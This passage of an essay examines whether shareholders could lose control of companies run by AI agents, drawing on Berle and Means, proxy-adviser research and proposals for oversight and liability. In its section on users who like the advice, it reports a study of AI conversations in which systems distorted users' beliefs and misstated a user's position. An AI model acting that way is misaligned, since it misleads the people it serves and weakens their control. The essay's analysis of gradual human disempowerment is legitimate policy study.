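### Owners who had already lost control

Shareholders lost control of many large companies long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined who controlled the 200 largest US companies outside finance. They classified 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, as controlled by managers who owned very little stock. At the telephone company AT&T, the largest shareholder owned less than 1% of the stock. Managers sent out the proxy forms, most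 shareholders signed them or threw them away, and the board in effect chose its own successors.

Berle and Means lacked good data on who held the shares, so they had to guess who controlled many of these companies. Their main point has still held up well. It is the best evidence that a company's owners can all be human and still have very little control over it, even when no technology more advanced than the mail is involved.

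Shareholders mostly did well under the arrangement, which supports the optimists. Managers needed investors' money and feared takeovers, and from the 1980s boards increasingly paid them in shares. Ownership has also become concentrated again. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, so a handful of people there could do much of what Ana can't.

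The comparison with AI fails mainly because the managers of 1932 were people. They bought groceries, retired and could go to prison, and their children had to live in the same country as everyone else's. The companies they ran also still needed human workers and customers. Berle and Means therefore described shareholders losing explicit control while companies depended on people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that humans could lose explicit control and also stop being needed. But a faithful AI agent could give small shareholders some of the control that Berle and Means thought they had lost.

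### Funds that vote as their adviser recommends

Better evidence exists on how advice becomes a default. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in 2015 that more than a quarter of US mutual funds relied almost entirely on recommendations from the proxy adviser ISS. Paul Rose, a law professor, looked for the most extreme cases and counted 114 institutions, together managing more than $5 trillion, that in 2020 voted almost exactly as ISS or Glass Lewis recommended. Critics call this robovoting, although people set it up and any of them could have changed it.

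Matching ISS's recommendations doesn't prove that a fund gave up its judgement. The fund may have chosen ISS because it already agreed with ISS's guidelines, and ISS consults investors when it writes them. Most ballot items are also routine, so a fund and ISS would usually agree even if each reviewed them carefully and independently.

Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen (2016) estimated the influence of the proxy adviser ISS by using a rule it applied in 2010 and 2011. ISS examined executive pay more closely if a company's share returns had fallen below a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were much alike, but those below were more likely to get a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support in the vote on pay by about 25 percentage points. That is a very large effect for an adviser that owned none of the shares, but it applies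 to advisory votes on pay at companies near the cutoff, and other votes may well depend less on advice.

Proxy advisers also differ from AI agents in ways that made them easier to resist. They published their guidelines, and people at ISS could explain a recommendation or testify before Congress. Their influence was reversible too, since JPMorgan stopped using them for US votes and Glass Lewis is ending its standard recommendations. These changes support the reply that people notice and replace whoever votes for them.

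But the people who noticed were mostly executives, who disliked losing votes on their pay, and politicians, who disliked the advisers' views on social issues. Savers had little part in it. An AI system that usually sided with management would anger fewer powerful people, and might stay in use longer even if it served savers worse. JPMorgan also replaced its advisers with just another source of advice.

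### People who like the advice

Owners will replace an agent only if they are dissatisfied with it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest dataset on whether people object when AI takes over their judgement. The study used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the risk that a user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. In one example, which is close to proxy voting, someone who wants to protect a forest has no time to write to the planners, so an AI system drafts the comment and misstates the person's position.

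The most common severe risk, a serious distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe risks became more common in conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

The ratings are more worrying, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. If shareholders behave the same way, they could prefer an agent that confidently decides everything to one that keeps asking what they want, and competition between suppliers would favour the agent that decides everything.

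The data come from situations very different from Norwell's, however. The risks were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, where people are often upset, and few people are upset about the appointment of an auditor. A thumbs-up right after a conversation also doesn't measure what the user thought a month later. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Ana may never get a similar sign that a vote was bad, because her 1,000 shares rarely change the result.

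### Rules that would reach Norwell

A ban on AI ownership would not have helped at Norwell, where people owned everything. Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI ownership among their suggested measures, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain from getting around it. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. At Norwell, that could mean a named person has to approve every vote on shares in another company in the group. The person might approve them all without reading them, but a journalist or a court could at least ask that person why.

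Strine would rely more on liability. If AI causes harm through a company that has no human managers, he wants courts to follow the chain of ownership upwards until they find a well-funded entity with human investors and a human board. If that entity can't pay in full, he wants its individual investors to pay the rest. He would also hold companies strictly liable at first, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He thinks a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense".

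This would give owners a strong reason to supervise their agents, and it would remove much of the appeal of Delaware's AIC. It might also deter small investors, since someone like Ana could owe money for a decision she had no power to stop. If the companies owned each other in a circle with no human owner, there would be nobody to pay.

A court would immediately find a human board at Norwell. Strine's proposal would make sure that somebody paid for defective pumps, but the directors could pay and still accept every AI report. He relies on the directors themselves to solve that problem. He recalls that the board of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, apparently never understood that the company's protection against a fall in its share price consisted almost entirely of its own shares. One clear question might have exposed this. Strine wants directors to see for themselves how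 their company's AI works, and to use AI to test their thinking without deferring to it. But he gave the original speech in April 2024, when the systems were far weaker, and directors would now find it much harder to spot a mistake in a report.

Owners could also ask for figures on how much the company relies on AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount they spend without supervision. Norwell could publish both, along with how often its directors rejected an AI recommendation. A low rejection rate could mean that the advice was good or that directors were deferring to it, so the board should sometimes have people decide a sample of questions before they see the AI's answer. Norwell could also operate without its agents for a week each year. If orders stopped going out, shareholders would learn how much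 it would cost to replace the agents, and could make the board train people or line up a second supplier.
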